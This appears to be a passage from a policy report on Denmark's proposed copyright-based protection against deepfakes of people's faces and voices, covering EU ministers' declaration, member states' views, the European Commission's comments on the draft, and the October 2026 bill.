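Hungary was the only member state that did not endorse the declaration, according to Creatives Unite's *Danish Presidency Declaration on Culture, Media and Democracy*. Hungary may not have objected to the line on replicas, since most of the text concerns the media and foreign interference. Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom also signed.

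Belgium and Estonia signed this declaration but not the Jutland Declaration, which Stage Olsen had secured less than a month earlier. Hungary signed only the Jutland Declaration. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, signed this one alongside the country's culture minister, so it was open to digital ministers, but Engel-Schmidt was the only Dane to sign.

The signatures are good evidence that governments accepted the aim, but weaker evidence that they wanted a law. The presidency's record, the Council of the EU's *Informal Meeting of Culture and Media Ministers* (2025), covers discussions of Ukrainian heritage, reliable news and European content. Its main conclusions do not mention deepfakes or anyone's likeness. On the media, ministers broadly agreed that they should focus more on implementing existing laws. When López announced that Spain had joined, he presented the declaration as a defence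 of culture and the media as safeguards of democracy, according to La Moncloa's *UE Council* (2025).

Engel-Schmidt also used the meeting to present a report by a Danish expert group on copyright and AI. One of its ten recommendations was protection against digital imitations of people's personal characteristics, according to IRIS, the Observatory's legal newsletter. But Foged reports that two others were especially relevant to EU-wide regulation. One called for compulsory arbitration in disputes over press publishers' rights. The other called for making clear that anyone who offers an AI system to the public is also communicating the works used to train it, which would help rights holders sue in European courts. The declaration included a sentence on likeness protection, but the more developed proposals for EU law concerned payment and licensing.

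### What governments told the presidency

Governments had already given more detailed views in their answers to the Council of the EU presidency's questionnaire on AI and copyright. The questionnaire covered likeness among many other subjects, including the AI Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

Nineteen member states answered the first eight questions and 20 answered the next 14, according to the presidency's summary, which the Council of the EU (2025) circulated to governments. For each of these questions, therefore, at least seven countries, possibly including Denmark, gave no answer. The summary leaves out the other 20 questions, which were meant only to help collect the views of interested groups.

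Karttunen reports that several member states, which are not named, stressed that concerns about protecting image, voice and likeness from deepfakes went beyond copyright. For example, a cloned voice that tricks a pensioner into transferring money is a matter for the police, and a fake of a candidate on the eve of a vote is a matter for election law. These governments did not oppose protecting people, but their position suggests that they were not ready to treat a copyright act as the main answer.

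The presidency found more agreement about artists. In a later Council of the EU paper, it concluded that rights holders, artists and performers across the EU shared concerns about the use of their works, images, voices and performances in synthetic media. It added that their rights were hard to enforce everywhere because the internet crosses borders. This is a fair argument for EU-wide action, since a Danish takedown may hide a video only in Denmark. However, the shared concerns described in the paper are closer to the performers' part of the Danish plan than to a right for every citizen. Electron Libre's *AI and copyright*, a report on the presidency's work that November, identifies transparency, licensing and press publishers' rights as the main themes.

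### Ireland, the Netherlands and the criminal law alternative

Ireland is the only country reported to have announced that it intended to follow Denmark's planned rules, and the claim comes from Engel-Schmidt, the Danish minister. Karttunen reports his statement but does not cite an Irish one. Patrick O'Donovan, the Irish minister for culture and communications, signed the November declaration, but it did not commit Ireland to any particular law. Engel-Schmidt had an interest in showing that his idea was gaining support, so his account is not enough to count Ireland as having adopted the Danish model.

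Hugenholtz reported on the Kluwer Copyright Blog in August 2025 that Dutch parliamentarians were considering a draft bill that would give every person a right over deepfakes of themselves. Like the Danish draft, it would create a "related right", the kind of right alongside copyright that already protects performers and record producers. The Dutch right would last for 70 years after death, compared with 50 under the Danish one. People could license deepfakes of themselves but could not transfer the whole right, except where a film or record producer had commissioned the deepfake. Hugenholtz's objection to the Danish draft applied equally to the Dutch bill.

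The two drafts look alike, but the Dutch idea probably did not come from Denmark. *Copyright extension*, a set of slides by Teilmann-Lock for the World Intellectual Property Organization, dates the possible Dutch proposal to July 2025, just after the Danish agreement, but traces it to an October 2024 paper by Dirk Visser, a Dutch professor of intellectual property law. Visser wrote the paper six months before Engel-Schmidt announced his plan, though the Danish publicity may still have encouraged the Dutch drafters.

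France and Italy both signed the declaration, and both have passed criminal laws on deepfakes. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from an EU information service for small companies, explains that France amended its criminal code to make it an offence to share AI-generated images or speech of someone without consent. The offence does not apply if the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes. Italy's 2025 AI law added criminal provisions on unlawfully sharing AI-generated or altered content.

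The French offence has much the same gap for labelled deepfakes as the Danish draft and differs mainly in its consequences. A French offender faces prosecution, whereas someone who broke the Danish rule would face removal of the video and perhaps a claim for damages. Criminal law is the stronger deterrent, but it helps less when nobody can find the offender, which is the situation the Danish plan was meant to improve.

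### The Commission's comments

Denmark withdrew its first notification of the draft on 22 October 2025 (European Commission, *Premature closure of the notification procedure*, 2025) and submitted a new one nine days later. The Commission sent its comments on 3 February 2026, the deadline for comments. Under the TRIS rules a country must take such comments into account as far as possible, but they do not stop it from adopting the law.

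The fullest account of the Commission's comments is Communia's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026). Communia campaigns for the public domain and had opposed the draft during the Danish consultation, so it had an interest in showing that the Commission agreed with it, but the article quotes the comments directly. *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*, a shorter summary in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, matches Communia's account on the performers' right, platforms and labels.

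The Commission's broadest objection was to Section 73a, the rule that covers everyone. Much like Hugenholtz, it argued that copyright exists to protect original creative work and support a market for it, and that personal features do not fit this purpose. It also objected to applying terms such as "making available to the public" to a face or voice, because EU law had developed them for works and other material that copyright law already protects. Danish rulings about faces could then presumably affect what those terms mean for songs and films. The Commission invited Denmark to consider "other instruments, other than copyright legislation".

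The Commission was commenting on the version that renamed the law the "Copyright etc. Act", so the new name evidently did not satisfy it. Communia wants Denmark to create a general personality right based on the principles Danish courts already apply to people's images. This is close in substance to what the ministry says it is doing.

In theory, most victims would lose little if the rule were moved to another law. The DSA's notice and action procedure covers anything illegal under national law, so the schoolteacher in Aarhus could still report the fake video. In practice, victims might lose more if Thomas Heldrup of the Danish Rights Alliance is right that platforms do not act on personality rights. The Commission's advice is legally neater, but it does not address that problem.

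The Commission's comments on Section 65a, the performers' right, were more technical and would be harder to address by moving text. The draft does not define an imitation of a performance. The Danish authorities treated one as a "manipulated reproduction", but EU law gives performers a reproduction right over recordings of their performances. If someone clones a singer's voice and has it sing a song she never sang, there is no recording of that performance to reproduce. The Commission wanted a clearer definition and reminded Denmark to preserve the balance between performers' rights and other fundamental rights, which Communia takes to mean applying copyright's existing exceptions properly.

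The Commission also considered the proposed term too long and asked Denmark to review it. According to Communia, EU law protects a performance for 50 years after it takes place, while the Danish draft would protect it against imitation until 50 years after the performer's death. For a concert in 2026 by a singer who dies in 2080, the EU term would end in 2076 and the Danish one in 2130.

The European Commission also commented on Article 17 of the copyright directive, which governs platforms' liability for uploads. In the notification the Commission published, Denmark had promised no additional obligations for platforms, yet it placed the performers' right under Article 17. The Commission thought this would in effect require platforms to filter uploads for realistic imitations of performances, which would extend Article 17 too far and could disrupt the single market. Such filtering would also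 be difficult, because software can compare an upload with a known recording, but a new song in a cloned voice may have no original to match.

The Commission wanted Denmark to give people more protection against labelled deepfakes. It pointed out that a label required by Article 50 of the AI Act could exclude a deepfake from the Danish protection. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission said such a label should not affect whether an imitation counts as confusingly similar. If Denmark followed this advice, the gym in Odense would need its former member's consent even if the words "made with AI" stayed on screen throughout. That would bring the law closer to the right to one's own face and voice that Engel-Schmidt had promised.

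Neither Communia nor Digital Policy Alert reports a reply from Denmark. Any reply would have been up to the culture ministry, which the notification lists as responsible for the draft. By then, Stage Olsen was on maternity leave and Christina Egelund was acting digital minister.

### The bill of October 2026

Zenia Stampe, the new culture minister, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026, B.T. reports. She belongs to a different party than former minister Engel-Schmidt, but her party, the Social Liberals, had backed the June 2025 agreement from outside the government.

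Much of the bill seems to have stayed the same. It still protects everyone against realistic imitations shared without consent and gives artists' performances additional protection. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), satire, parody and political or social criticism remain legal unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others.

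The clearest change is the starting date. The version sent to the Commission would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, but Stampe now hoped for a start around the new year, which would mean about 1 January 2027. It is less clear how far she followed the Commission, because neither B.T. nor The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reports a change to the performers' term, the role of Article 17 or the treatment of labelled deepfakes.

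Stampe's experience shows why labels matter. Someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told the news agency Ritzau, whose report B.T. carried, that the video might have ended with a note calling it satire or appeared on a satire page, but that seeing her own face and body manipulated still felt very intrusive. At worst, she said, people could mistake the figure for her. Under the version that went to the Commission, such a video could well be legal, either as satire or because its label made confusion unlikely. But a note only at the end would be a weak defence, since many viewers would have stopped watching by then.

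She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a politician from the Socialist People's Party, whose likeness people had misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. Stampe accepted that it would be hard to tell real satire from satire used as an excuse, and said the courts would have to decide. But when Hønge reports a post, the platform must judge whether it is satire long before any court does, and a cautious company may remove a joke.

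Stampe said a main goal was to make "the tech giants" take manipulated content down quickly, The News International reports. The draft Denmark sent to the Commission set no deadline for this, since it placed no new duties on platforms. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent, IP Helpdesk notes. Stampe's bill would give victims a clearer reason to demand removal, but if it also placed no new duties on platforms, the speed would still depend on the platforms and on how firmly regulators enforce the DSA.

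When she introduced the bill, it still needed parliament's approval. Her preferred date left the Folketing less than three months to pass it.

### Steps at EU level

The European Parliament adopted a report on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026 by a large majority, according to AI Law Wiki's *News EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026*. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, drafted it. It mainly called for reform to stop AI companies from training their systems on copyrighted works without permission. That would help a novelist whose books were used as training data, but it would not give the schoolteacher in Aarhus a right over her face. As an own-initiative report, it puts political pressure on the Commission but does not start the legislative process.

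The review of the 2019 copyright directive, which the Commission was preparing when the Danish presidency ended, offers a more direct route. Karttunen linked the timing of the review to the Danish initiative. The directive already governs how platforms treat protected material, so the review would be a natural place to settle whether performers can stop digital replicas of their performances. A right for everyone would fit less well, because the Commission has told Denmark that copyright is the wrong law for such a right.

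The EU's binding measures specifically against unwanted replicas of real people deal with sexual images. The directive on violence against women covers sharing intimate deepfakes without consent, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban tools for making them. Neither helps against most other imitations. Karttunen suggests that the Danish initiative may show the need for a new EU-wide category of illegal content. If realistic imitations without consent were illegal in every member state, which Denmark cannot achieve alone, the teacher's notice could get the fake video removed for her cousin in Malmö as well as for her neighbours. The Commission would have to propose such a law, and its comments to Denmark suggest that it would look for an approach outside copyright.
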